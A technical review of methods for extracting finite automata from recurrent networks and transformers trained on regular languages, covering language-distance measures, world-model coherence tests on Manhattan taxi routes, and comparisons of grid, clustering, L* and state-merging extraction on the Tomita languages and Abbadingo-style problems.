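On random strings of 100 symbols, the extracted machine gives a wrong answer 2.7% of the time, but 99% of the strings it accepts are invalid. F1 shows the same problem as the Jaccard distance J, since it equals 2(1 − J)/(2 − J). It falls from 0.79 at length 10 to 0.02 at length 100. Both the error rate and the Jaccard distance therefore mean little without the string length used to measure them.

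### Distances that cover all lengths

Parker, Yancey and Yancey (2016), in *Regular Language Distance and Entropy*, looked for a single number to measure the distance between two languages over strings of every length. They couldn't simply use the limit of the Jaccard distance as length grows, because this limit doesn't always exist. For example, the distance between the set of all binary strings and the set of those with even length is 0 at even lengths and 1 at odd lengths. Counting all strings up to a given length reduces the oscillation, but the distance still alternates between about 1/3 and 2/3.

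Parker and colleagues solve this problem by averaging the distances. If J_i is the Jaccard distance on all strings of up to i symbols, the Cesàro Jaccard distance is the limit of the average of J_1 to J_n as n grows. They prove that this limit exists for every pair of regular languages.

Their other distances use the entropy of a language, which measures how fast its number of strings grows:

h(L) = lim (1/n) · log₂(number of strings in L with up to n symbols)

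To calculate h, one removes the states that can't lead to acceptance, writes the remaining transitions as a matrix of counts, and takes the base-2 logarithm of its largest eigenvalue. This gives 0.879 for language 4 and 0.947 for the language that forbids only 0000. The entropy distance is the entropy of the symmetric difference divided by the entropy of the union. The entropy sum is the entropy of the false accepts plus that of the false rejects.

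The table applies these distances to four wrong machines. An empty set counts as having zero entropy.

| Target | Extracted machine | Disagreement on long strings | Cesàro Jaccard | Entropy distance | Entropy sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 4 | Forbids only 0000 | Falls towards 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.947 |
| Language 7 | Allows one block too many | Falls towards 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Language 5 | Wrong only on strings that begin with twenty 1s | About one in a million | 0.000004 | 1 | 2 |
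| Language 5 | Wrong on every string | 100% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The Cesàro Jaccard distance gives sensible results for language 5, but Parker and colleagues show that it is exactly 0 or 1 for most pairs of languages. It is 1 whenever the union of the two languages has a higher entropy than their intersection, so a machine that accepts everything and one that forbids only 0000 are both at distance 1 from language 4. It is 0 whenever the strings on which they disagree have a lower entropy than the union. For example, a machine that accepts everything is at distance 0 from the set of strings that contain 000, although it is wrong on 504 of the 1,024 strings of length 10.

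The entropy distance is 1 whenever the two languages have different entropies, and Parker and colleagues themselves advise against it. They prefer the entropy sum, which varies more smoothly when there are errors of both kinds. But constant factors don't affect entropy, so the entropy sum is the same for a machine that errs on one string in a million as for one that errs on all of them. The sum is also zero whenever the number of errors grows only polynomially with string length, so even a machine that rejects everything is at distance zero from language 7.

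None of these distances captures similarity between languages that have no strings in common. Parker and colleagues give the example of a language whose strings are one or more a's and a language whose strings are a single b followed by any number of a's. The languages differ only in the first symbol, yet their Jaccard distance is 1. A distance based on the number of edits needed to turn a string of one language into a string of the other would avoid this.

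For benchmark languages, a table of exact disagreements by string length is usually more useful than any single limit. It takes little work to produce and shows whether errors occur mostly in short or long strings.

### Comparing states and transitions

A distance between languages doesn't show which part of a machine is wrong. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov, in *Automated Comparison of State-Based Software Models*, compare the machines' diagrams as well. Their LTSDiff algorithm works out which states in one machine correspond to which in the other. For machines with at most one transition per state and symbol, it scores each pair of states a and b by

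S(a, b) = ½ · Σ (1 + k·S(a′, b′)) / (number of different symbols on transitions out of a or b)

The sum covers the symbols on outgoing transitions from both states, and a′ and b′ are the states each symbol leads to. The constant k, 0.5 by default, reduces the influence of distant states. Each score depends on others, so the algorithm solves for them all as a system of linear equations. It calculates a second set of scores in the same way from the incoming transitions and averages the two.

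The algorithm then picks the pairs of states that clearly score better than the alternatives. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov call these pairs landmarks, and the algorithm matches the surrounding states outwards from them. The unmatched transitions form a list of additions and removals that would turn one machine into the other. Precision is the share of the extracted machine's transitions that have a match, and recall is the same share for the true automaton. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

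The F-measure depends on how states are matched as well as on the machines. Without their sinks, the true automaton in the running example has five transitions and the extracted machine has seven. If states are matched by how many 0s they have just read, all five of the true automaton's transitions are paired and two of the extracted machine's are left over, which gives an F-measure of 0.83. The algorithm could instead start by matching the two states that have no transition on 0, then match their neighbours (the states that lead to them on 0 and the start states they return to on 1). This pairs only four transitions and gives 0.67.

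Finding landmarks also depends on states having different sets of symbols, as they often do in software models with large alphabets. In the true automaton for language 5, every state has one transition in and one out for each symbol. Comparing it with an identical copy gives every pair of states the same score, so there are no landmarks. The algorithm then begins from the two start states, which works here. If the comparison covers only transitions, swapping the accepting and rejecting states leaves the score at a perfect 1.

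Walkinshaw and Bogdanov tested how closely structural and language similarity scores agree. They made random changes to 900 random machines with 20 to 270 states and compared each changed machine with its original. The structural scores mostly stayed above 0.8, while the language scores ranged from 0 to 1. Removing one transition barely changes a machine's diagram but can remove a large part of its language, especially if the transition is near the start state.

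The language score is an F-measure on a W-method test set. Generating the tests from both machines ensures that at least one test reveals a difference if the machines differ, but the score still depends on which test strings the method produces. Random walks through the machines tended to give higher scores because they often missed hard-to-reach states.

A case study used a Markov method and evidence-driven state merging (EDSM) to reconstruct a known model of a CVS client, a version-control program, from examples of its behaviour.

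| Method | Language F-measure | Language balanced accuracy | Structural precision | Structural recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| EDSM | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The two language measures rank the methods in opposite orders. The Markov machine rejected many valid sequences, while the EDSM machine accepted many invalid ones. The structural comparison showed that the methods had recovered largely different parts of the true machine, which suggested combining them. Structural comparison is most useful for this kind of diagnosis, but a high structural score is weak evidence that a machine gives the right answers.

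### Testing a network's states without extracting a machine

All the comparisons so far need an extracted machine. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead test whether a network itself treats strings as the true automaton does. They start from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, under which a language is regular exactly when it has finitely many classes of equivalent strings, and its minimal DFA then has one state for each class. Two strings are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always produces two accepted strings or two rejected ones.

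This suggests two tests for a network that predicts the next symbol. The compression test takes two strings that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two strings that lead to different states and checks whether the continuations the network allows differ where they should. The network allows a continuation if it gives every symbol in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

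The distinction test uses the boundary between two strings, which is the set of shortest continuations that the true automaton allows after the first string but not after the second. Recall is the share of this true boundary that the network also allows only after the first string. Precision is the share of the network's own boundary that the true automaton allows only after the first string. In the compression test, the true boundary is empty, so a pair of strings scores 1 if the network's boundary is empty too and 0 otherwise.

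The measures assume that every state except the sink accepts, which is true of languages 1, 4 and 7. If the target is language 4, a network that has learned to forbid only 0000 would pass every compression test, because its answers depend only on how many 0s it has just read. But it would fail on distinction, because in language 4 the continuation 00 is allowed after 1 and forbidden after 10, and the network allows it after both. Its recall would be 0 for all three pairs of states that have a boundary, and its precision would average one third.

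Vafa and colleagues argue that checking only the next symbol can hide such errors. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which seven columns hold 1,000 discs each and play continues until the board is full. A model that always gives each column the same probability predicts the legal moves correctly in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full, but its recall on the distinction test is 0.

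### The taxi-route experiment

Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin and a destination, followed by directions such as north or south-east and an end marker. The legal routes form a regular language. Its automaton has one state for each combination of current intersection and destination, about 21 million in all, plus one end state.

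Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of route in the city: shortest paths between real taxi pick-ups and drop-offs (2.9 million sequences), shortest paths after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic ("noisy" paths, 31 million), and random walks (91 million). No origin–destination pair appeared in both training and test data.

The table compares the paper's measures with two older ones. The next-turn test checks whether the model's most likely next direction is legal. The location probe is a linear classifier trained to predict the current intersection from the model's internal state.

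| Training routes | Next-turn test | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were legal, and the shortest-path model found the true shortest path 97% of the time. But when two routes had reached the same intersection with the same destination, it usually allowed different continuations after each. The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly but treated identical states differently half the time.

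The weaknesses mattered when Vafa and colleagues introduced detours by replacing some of each model's turns with other legal ones. With a 1% chance of a random detour at each turn, the shortest-path model's share of legal routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced legal routes 97% of the time with a 50% chance of a detour.

The compression score is strict, because a pair of routes fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations breaks the rule. If all pairs were equally difficult, a failure rate of just 2.3% per continuation would lower the score to 0.50. But rare failures don't explain the shortest-path model's score, which was 0.14 with 10 samples and 0.10 with 30. If every pair had the same small chance of failure on each sample, a score of 0.10 with 30 samples would mean about 0.46 with 10. The actual score was much lower, so most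 pairs must have failed within the first 10 samples.

The threshold also affects the scores considerably. In a smaller test, lowering it from 1% to 0.01% raised the random-walk model's compression score from 0.46 to 0.79, while its distinction precision and recall stayed at 1.00 and 0.97. At 0.0001%, compression reached 0.99 but distinction recall dropped to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes any of the models coherent. This is convincing for the two shortest-path models, but the random-walk model looks much better at 0.01% than in the main results, so a single threshold is not enough to judge a model.

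A transformer trained on synthetic games of the board game Othello came close to perfect scores on these tests, with 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. One trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. In both the Othello and taxi experiments, networks trained on varied or random sequences tracked state better than those trained on realistic ones.

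Vafa and colleagues also gave eight large language models a seating puzzle with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full arrangement, but scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. These tests used prompts and only five sampled continuations, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

### Later state-level measures

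Later work has looked for states inside the network as well as in its outputs. Zhang, Du and Jin (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, studied transformers that write out intermediate steps while tracking a state. They applied measures also called compression and distinction to groups of neurons in the late layers, and found that the groups for each state were nearly 100% accurate. This is evidence that the network represents the states, but it isn't enough to show that the network's predictions are consistent with them. The taxi models also encoded location well and still failed the tests on continuations.

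Other researchers use the taxi task to test new training methods. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact* (2025) introduces NextLat, which trains a transformer to predict its next internal state and is meant to give it a more compact model of the world. Zhong (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, found that training a model to predict several tokens at once can encourage illegal shortcuts in its internal representation. Tying the predictions to the true sequence of hidden states reduced these shortcuts and made the model more robust to disturbances.

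The *World Modeling on Manhattan taxi rides* page on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores for NextLat alongside standard next-token training (GPT) and two methods that predict several tokens (MTP and JTP).

| Method | Next-turn test | Legal routes | Compression | Robustness to detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 100% | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| MTP | 100% | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
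| JTP | 100% | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| NextLat | 100% | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

All four methods pass the next-turn test, with compression scores ranging from 0.32 to 0.71. But these scores do not predict how well the methods handle detours. JTP handles them slightly better than GPT with half the compression score, and MTP matches NextLat despite a lower score. Vafa and colleagues found that the model with the best state-level scores was also the most robust, but they compared only three models, trained on different kinds of route.

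## Comparisons of extraction methods on small languages

Researchers have tried four main ways of extracting an automaton from a network trained on a small regular language. They divide the network's state space into a fixed grid, cluster its hidden states, learn from its outputs on queried strings, or merge the states of a tree of example strings. Most studies report that their method usually recovers the true automaton. But the studies trained and selected their networks differently, and some count an automaton as correct even when it is not equivalent to the true one.

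### Automata that outperform their networks

The grid method goes back to Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*. According to an online summary, *Giles et al. (1992)*, they started training on a small random set of strings and added a few more each time the network had learned the set or used up its allotted training time. Watrous and Kuhn (1991) also extracted an automaton from a second-order network in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*.

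*Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) measures the quality of automata extracted by dividing each hidden unit's range into q equal intervals. For a network with N hidden units, this gives a grid of q^N cells. The algorithm starts from the network's initial state and tries every input symbol. When the network enters a new cell, the algorithm adds that cell to the automaton as a state and continues from there. When the network enters a cell it has already visited, the algorithm adds a transition to the existing state and stops exploring that path. Most cells remain empty, which keeps the search manageable for small networks.

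The target was a single random language over two symbols with a ten-state minimal DFA. Omlin and Giles listed 1,000 strings, shortest first, alternating between accepted and rejected ones. They trained 25 networks with eight hidden units on the whole list, and 25 more on each of four shorter lists made up of the first 700, 300, 100 and 50 strings. They extracted automata from every network by dividing each hidden unit's activation range into two to ten intervals. They discarded automata that misclassified a training string and called the rest consistent. The table gives average error rates against the target language.

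| Training strings | Network, up to 15 symbols | Smallest consistent automaton, up to 15 symbols | Network, 1,000 symbols | Smallest consistent automaton, 1,000 symbols | Other consistent automata, 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 1.63% | 0.10% | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
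| 50 | 57.96% | 39.53% | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

With 300 or more training strings, the smallest automaton consistent with the training set was clearly better than the network it came from. With 100, the two were equally poor on short strings, so the averages don't quite support Omlin and Giles's conclusion that the automaton was always better. With 50, the smallest automaton was wrong about 40% of the time despite classifying every training string correctly, so consistency with a small training set is weak evidence that an automaton is right.

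The top row shows that automata can have high accuracy but lower fidelity. On strings of 1,000 symbols, the networks were wrong 4.59% of the time and the smallest automata 0.02%, so the two must have disagreed on between 4.57% and 4.61% of the strings. The automata were therefore 99.98% accurate, but their fidelity was only about 95.4%.

The difference arises because a network's state vector rarely returns to exactly the same point, and over a long string the small deviations can add up until the network gives a wrong answer. The algorithm removes these deviations because it treats every vector in a cell as the same state and follows transitions only from the first vector that reached the cell. The resulting automaton describes what the network would do without this drift, which makes it useful for finding the rule behind the training data but misleading for predicting the network's answers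 to long inputs.

The rule for choosing an automaton may even favour lower fidelity. Omlin and Giles suggest that the larger consistent automata overfit the training data. But these automata, which come from finer grids, may instead reproduce more of the network's own mistakes, since their error rates on long strings were almost the same as the networks'. However, the errors may have been on different strings, and Omlin and Giles did not measure fidelity directly.

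### Clustering hidden states

A grid becomes impractical for large networks because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. In 2017, Wang and colleagues instead used k-means clustering, which sorts the hidden-state vectors into K groups by distance. For each group and input symbol, they kept only the most frequent transition, then minimized the resulting automaton.

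For each Tomita language, they trained ten second-order networks with different random starting states on strings of 3 to 15 symbols. They ran the extraction on each network with every K from 3 to 15, producing 130 automata per language. The share they counted as correct ranged from 50% for language 3 to 100% for language 1 and averaged 75%. The starting state strongly affected the results when K was small but made little difference when K was large.

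These success rates are too strict in one respect, because they include values of K that were bound to fail. The successful automata for language 3 had six states, so most or all of the runs with three to five clusters, 30 of the 130, could not succeed. The rates are also too lenient, because an automaton counted as correct if it made no errors on test strings of 3 to 15 symbols. The successful automata for languages 3, 4 and 7 had six, five and seven states, while the true automata have five, four and five. The extra states arose because the networks never saw strings of fewer than three symbols, and the automata misclassified some of these short strings. The product construction would have shown that these automata are not equivalent to the true ones.

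Extraction succeeded more often on larger networks. For language 3, extraction from a network with eight hidden units failed for every K from 6 to 20. With nine or ten units it succeeded only when K was above 12, and with more than ten units it succeeded almost every time. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger networks separate their states more clearly.

They also compared networks and automata on 100,000 strings of 200 symbols at different points in training.

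| Language | Training epochs | Network errors | Automaton errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8,451 | 99,771 |
| 3 | 20 | 53 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 34,390 | 49,762 |
| 4 | 10 | 28,179 | 0 |
| 5 | 630 | 7,953 | 8,035 |
| 5 | 640 | 0 | 0 |

After ten epochs on language 4, the automaton made no errors and the network made 28,179, so the automaton's accuracy was 100% but its fidelity to the network was 71.8%. After ten epochs on language 3, the network was right on more than 91% of the strings, but the automaton agreed with it on fewer than 9%. For language 5, extraction produced a correct automaton only when the network stopped making mistakes.

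The zero errors for languages 3 and 4 are weaker evidence than they seem. Wang and colleagues kept the natural proportions of accepted and rejected strings, and only about one in 17 million random strings of 200 symbols belongs to language 4. Even fewer belong to language 3. The test sets for these two languages therefore almost certainly contained no accepted strings, so a machine that rejects everything would also have made no errors.

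The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' most surprising result, that even incorrect automata can outperform the networks they were extracted from. They trained networks with nine hidden units on languages 3 and 4 until the networks made no errors on short test strings. The extracted automata were only 93% and 98% accurate on those strings. On strings of 20 to 200 symbols, the networks made more errors as length increased and the automata made fewer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the growing share of rejected strings, most of which the incorrect automata also reject. A class-balanced test would show whether the automata had any advantage beyond rejecting almost every string.

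### Which types of network cause failures

In 2018, Wang and colleagues applied the same clustering procedure to five types of recurrent network: second-order networks, Elman networks (the simplest type), LSTMs, gated recurrent units (GRUs) and multiplicative-integration networks. LSTMs and GRUs use gates to control their memory. Multiplicative-integration networks approximate the second-order update by multiplying the contributions of the input and the previous state. All networks for a given language had about the same number of parameters and reached 100% accuracy on the training strings.

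Every type gave some correct automata on the easier languages, but success rates for most types rarely exceeded 50% except on language 1. For language 2, automata from Elman networks had an accuracy close to 100%, but only about 10% were entirely correct.

On languages 5 and 6, only second-order and multiplicative-integration networks gave any correct automata, though the paper's discussion of accuracy contradicts this by listing multiplicative-integration networks among the failures on language 5. The poor results for LSTMs and GRUs surprised Wang and colleagues because these networks learned the training strings fastest. The researchers suggest that gated networks may not keep different states far apart in space. K-means would then put those states in the same cluster, even though the gates can still distinguish them.

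If this explanation is right, extraction failed because of the method, not because of what the networks learned. A method that uses a network's outputs instead of distances between its hidden states should then work on the same types of network.

### Learning from queries

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used the L* algorithm to extract automata from GRUs and LSTMs. They answered membership queries by running the network, and equivalence queries by comparing the automaton that L* proposed with a rough second automaton based on the network's hidden states.

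The second automaton starts with all hidden states in a single region. The algorithm explores both automata in parallel and looks for conflicts. If two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed automaton, some continuation must distinguish those states, since L* always proposes a minimal DFA. The algorithm appends this continuation to both strings and runs the network on the results. If the network classifies either string differently from the proposed automaton, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the region has combined states that should be separate, so the algorithm splits it and restarts the comparison. When no conflicts remain, it accepts the proposed automaton.

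Every counterexample found this way is genuine, because it has been checked against the network. The algorithm can still accept an incorrect automaton, because both automata can be wrong in the same way. In one experiment, it accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language.

Weiss and colleagues trained one GRU per Tomita language, each with two layers of 100 units. Their method recovered all seven languages, including 5 and 6, in under two seconds each. This supports the idea that clustering caused the earlier failures with GRUs, although the networks and their training also differed.

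They then trained 54 networks on random languages with five or ten states and three or five symbols, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. They report recovering the exact target language in 36 cases. The same number of extracted automata had the right number of states, so the result can be broken down by network size.

| Units per layer | Automata with the right number of states | Of these, stopped by the time limit |
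|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 of 18 | 2 |
| 100 | 11 of 18 | 1 |
| 500 | 17 of 18 | 7 |

The largest networks seem much easier to extract from, as in the 2017 experiments with clustering, but part of this effect may come from the time limit. Larger networks take longer to run, so the algorithm has less opportunity to find rare mistakes and add states to fix them. When time runs out, it returns its latest proposal without having accepted it. Seven of the 17 successes with the largest networks ended this way.

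Many of the failures were also very faithful to their networks. Three automata extracted from GRUs trained on ten-state languages had 11, 11 and 155 states, yet agreed with their networks on more than 99.8% of random strings at every length tested. L* adds a state only when the network's outputs require it, so the extra states probably describe mistakes made by the networks rather than by the extraction. Because the automata reproduce these mistakes, they would fail a comparison with the true automaton.

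### The comparison with a fixed grid

Weiss and colleagues also ran the grid method of Omlin and Giles on the same networks, with two intervals per unit. The method did not finish within 1,000 seconds on any of the networks trained on ten-state languages. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states and lacked the transitions needed to process most long strings. On the long strings they could process, they were often more than 99% accurate.

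A separate set of runs had a 50-second limit. For LSTMs with 50 units per layer and five-state targets over three symbols, the partial automata had about 3,100 states. They could process every string of five symbols, but only 31% of strings of ten symbols and no strings of 50 symbols.

This is good evidence that a fixed grid doesn't scale to networks of this size. It doesn't contradict the results of Omlin and Giles, whose networks had eight hidden units. With two intervals per unit, the grid has 256 cells for eight units, but about 10¹⁵ for 50.

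### Mistakes in networks that looked perfect

The search for counterexamples also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognize simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexamples in 400 seconds beyond one that the experimenters had supplied. Zero errors in 2,000 test strings implies an error rate below 0.15%, at 95% confidence, but only for strings drawn in the same way as the test set.

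Another LSTM learned strings of letters that also contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with 100% accuracy on both training and test data. L* proposed the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds, but 85 seconds later the search found that the network accepted "aca11", which is not in the language. After 400 seconds, the automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on more than 99.9% of strings at every length tested. It was more faithful to the network than the earlier automaton but less like the target language. With the 30-second limit from the random-language experiments, the run would have returned the correct automaton and counted as a success.

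A test on balanced brackets compared two ways of finding counterexamples, a search based on hidden states and random sampling. The networks were trained on strings of letters and brackets, with the brackets nested up to 11 deep. With the search based on hidden states, both the GRU and the LSTM gave automata that handled brackets up to depth 8 and had a fidelity of 99.98% on the training strings. With random sampling, the GRU's automaton reached depth 2 and the LSTM's depth 3, with fidelities of 87.12% and 94.19%. A random string is unlikely to contain deeply nested brackets, so sampling rarely reveals that the automaton handles too few levels. K-means with up to 100 clusters produced automata that were only approximately right up to depth 3.

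In a longer version of the study, Weiss and colleagues again found large, complex automata for some targets with small DFAs, and traced them to networks that had failed to learn the intended rule. A large automaton can therefore be a sign that the network has not learned its target, provided that the extraction method doesn't add unnecessary states.

### Other ways to search for counterexamples

Tests guided by the current automaton, such as those of the W-method, don't need access to hidden states, and they have found counterexamples to automata that other extraction methods had returned as final. In *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, Muškardin (2024) treats recurrent networks as black boxes and applies automata learning to networks trained on the Tomita languages and balanced brackets.

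Some learning algorithms rely more on these tests than others. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) compare L* with KV, which learns from the same two kinds of query. Both reach the same final automaton if the tests find every counterexample. KV needs n rounds of learning for an automaton with n states, while L* needs fewer because it explores more systematically between tests. A weak search for counterexamples should therefore harm KV more. But KV's small steps are useful for networks that no finite automaton can match, because the experimenter can stop early with a smaller automaton.

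Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud combine L* with a hidden-state search that divides the network's state space with hyperplanes (flat boundaries), whereas Weiss and colleagues mainly used curved boundaries.

### Merging states

*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) builds an automaton from the network's behavior on a sample of strings, without equivalence queries. The method first builds a tree with one state for every prefix in the sample. For each prefix, the tree records whether the network accepts it and the network's hidden-state vector after reading it. Before merging, the tree can accept only strings that it contains. The algorithm then merges two states if the network accepts both or rejects both and their vectors point in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.99). Merging creates loops, which allow the automaton to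 accept strings outside the sample.

They trained simple recurrent networks with 100 hidden units, each on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols with a label after every prefix. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on longer held-out strings, so accuracy and fidelity were the same on those strings. For extraction they used 300 strings of ten symbols and repeated the process with five different samples. They tested the automata on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols and compared the method with k-means using 20 clusters.

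| Language | State merging | K-means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 99.62% | 57.35% |

State merging recovered languages 1 to 6 from every sample and language 7 from three of the five. Larger samples helped. About 25 strings were enough for language 5, but even 500 did not guarantee the right automaton for language 7.

The similarity threshold also affects the extracted automaton. For language 2, a threshold of 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. A threshold of 0.99 gave a correct automaton with many redundant states, which minimization removed.

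Merrill and Tsilivis also found that training a network for longer can make extraction easier even when its accuracy is already perfect. Their network for language 6 had 100% accuracy on held-out strings after both two and 20 epochs, but extracting a correct automaton took far fewer example strings after 20. For languages 1 to 6, the number of states after merging but before minimization also tended to fall with further training. This suggests that vectors that represent the same state gradually move closer together as training continues. Two studies may therefore get different results from equally accurate networks because one trained them for longer.

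### Transformers

Transformers carry no state from symbol to symbol, so most of these methods need changes before they can use a transformer's internal representations. Membership queries still work because they require only the model's output for each string.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, note that automaton extraction has helped explain recurrent networks but that few researchers have applied it to transformers. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, use extraction to study which regular languages a one-layer transformer can learn and extend to longer strings. They also identify failures in which the transformer misrecognizes the symbols that determine the current state, and trace them to saturation of its attention mechanism, which controls how much weight each position receives.

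This kind of failure differs from the drift in recurrent networks, but it raises the same choice of whether the extracted automaton should include it. An automaton that leaves the failures out may describe the target language better, but it describes the transformer less accurately.

### Which results are comparable

The main experiments on recurrent networks differ in almost every part of their design.

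| Study | Networks used for extraction | Number of networks | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omlin and Giles | Second-order, no errors on training strings | 25 per training set, all for one language | Low error rate against the target |
| Wang and colleagues, 2017 | Second-order, no errors on short test strings | 10 per language | No errors on strings of 3 to 15 symbols |
| Wang and colleagues, 2018 | Five types, no errors on training strings | 10 per type and language | No errors on test strings of up to 16 symbols |
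| Weiss and colleagues | GRU and LSTM, at least 99.9% on held-out strings | 1 per Tomita language, 54 for random languages | Exact target language |
| Merrill and Tsilivis | Simple recurrent, 100% on held-out strings | 1 per language | Exact target language |

The most reliable comparisons apply two methods to the same networks. Weiss and colleagues compared queries with a fixed grid, and Merrill and Tsilivis compared state merging with k-means. In both cases, however, the researchers had designed one of the methods and tested the other with few settings. Weiss and colleagues used a grid with two intervals per unit. Omlin and Giles had tried up to ten, but more intervals would have made Weiss and colleagues' grid even larger. Merrill and Tsilivis used 20 clusters for k-means and reported that changing this number made little difference.

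Comparisons between studies can mislead, as the results for k-means show. In 2018, Wang and colleagues never extracted a correct automaton for languages 5 and 6 from Elman networks with k-means. Merrill and Tsilivis used k-means on the same type of network and succeeded on both. Network size probably doesn't explain the difference, since the parameter count implies that the earlier networks for language 5 had about 170 hidden units, more than the 100 in the later study. The later networks were trained on much longer strings, with a label after every symbol instead of only at the end, and the later study used more clusters. Any of these changes could explain the better results, so the 2018 failures don't show that Elman networks are unsuitable for extraction.

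Language 7 shows the opposite pattern. K-means was close to chance on it in the study by Merrill and Tsilivis, but in 2017 Wang and colleagues judged at least half of their k-means automata correct for every language. Which language is hardest evidently depends on the network and the training data as well as the extraction method.

Selecting accurate networks also makes success rates look higher than they would be in practice. Weiss and colleagues report 36 successes out of 54, but they included only networks that were at least 99.9% accurate on held-out strings and do not say how many they discarded. When a network had not learned its target, their method usually built a large automaton and ran out of time.

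The number of runs can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues' 130 extractions per language came from only ten networks, so a problem with one network could affect 13 results. Merrill and Tsilivis varied the strings used for extraction but not the network. Even if their five runs on language 7 were independent, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%.

Dave and colleagues come closest to comparing the methods on equal terms. They trained 3,600 networks of four types on the seven Tomita languages and four bracket languages, with ten random seeds. They extracted 18,000 automata with clustering methods and 3,600 with L*. Clustering did better overall, and second-order networks gave the best results. But on the Tomita languages, L* and clustering performed about equally well when the networks were perfectly trained. The overall advantage of clustering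 must therefore come from imperfect networks, the bracket languages or both. For imperfect networks, accuracy alone isn't enough to judge which method is better, because L* is designed to reproduce a network's mistakes, while clustering tends to remove them.

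## Larger test suites and competitions with known languages

The Tomita languages are too small to show how an extraction method performs on automata with hundreds of states or dozens of symbols. Most larger suites test tasks other than extraction. Abbadingo One, StaMinA and PAutomaC are competitions in learning an automaton from example strings. MLRegTest provides languages for training networks and measures how well the networks learn them. TAYSIR, a 2023 competition, is the closest to extraction, because its organisers supplied trained networks and asked participants for simpler models of them.

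Learning an automaton from examples is difficult because there may be too few of them. When extracting one from a network, we can label any string by running the network, but we have to deal with its mistakes.

### Random machines and scarce examples

Lang, Pearlmutter and Price (1998), in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition*, made a similar complaint about earlier studies of neural networks. Their competition used random binary DFAs with nominal sizes of 64, 128, 256 and 512 states. To make a DFA of nominal size n, they drew a random graph with 5n/4 states and two transitions out of each, kept the states reachable from a random start state, and flipped a coin to decide whether each state accepts. They drew strings uniformly from all those of up to 2·log₂ n + 3 symbols, which gives 65,535 possible strings for 64 states and about 4.2 million for 512.

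Each size came with four amounts of training data, the largest of which was only for practice. Participants had to label 1,800 new strings. The server reported only whether at least 99% of the labels were right, so participants couldn't improve a solution by tracking its score.

Participants solved nine of the twelve challenge problems. Rodney Price solved the 512-state problem with 60,000 training strings by inventing evidence-driven state merging (EDSM). Merging two states of the example tree forces their continuations to merge too, so labels from different branches can be compared. EDSM rejects any merge that produces conflicting labels and ranks the rest by how many labels match. Hugues Juillé added a search over the first few merges and solved the 64-state problem with only 1,521 strings. The other three equally sparse problems remained unsolved.

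After the competition, Lang and colleagues ran EDSM on 100 new random problems of each kind. The table covers the two sparsest levels.

| Nominal states | Training strings, second-sparsest level | Median error | Training strings, sparsest level | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,499 | 0.4% | 1,521 | 48% |
| 128 | 7,553 | 0.14% | 4,382 | 48% |
| 256 | 19,834 | 0.14% | 11,255 | 50% |
| 512 | 60,000 | 0.04% | 32,500 | 50% |

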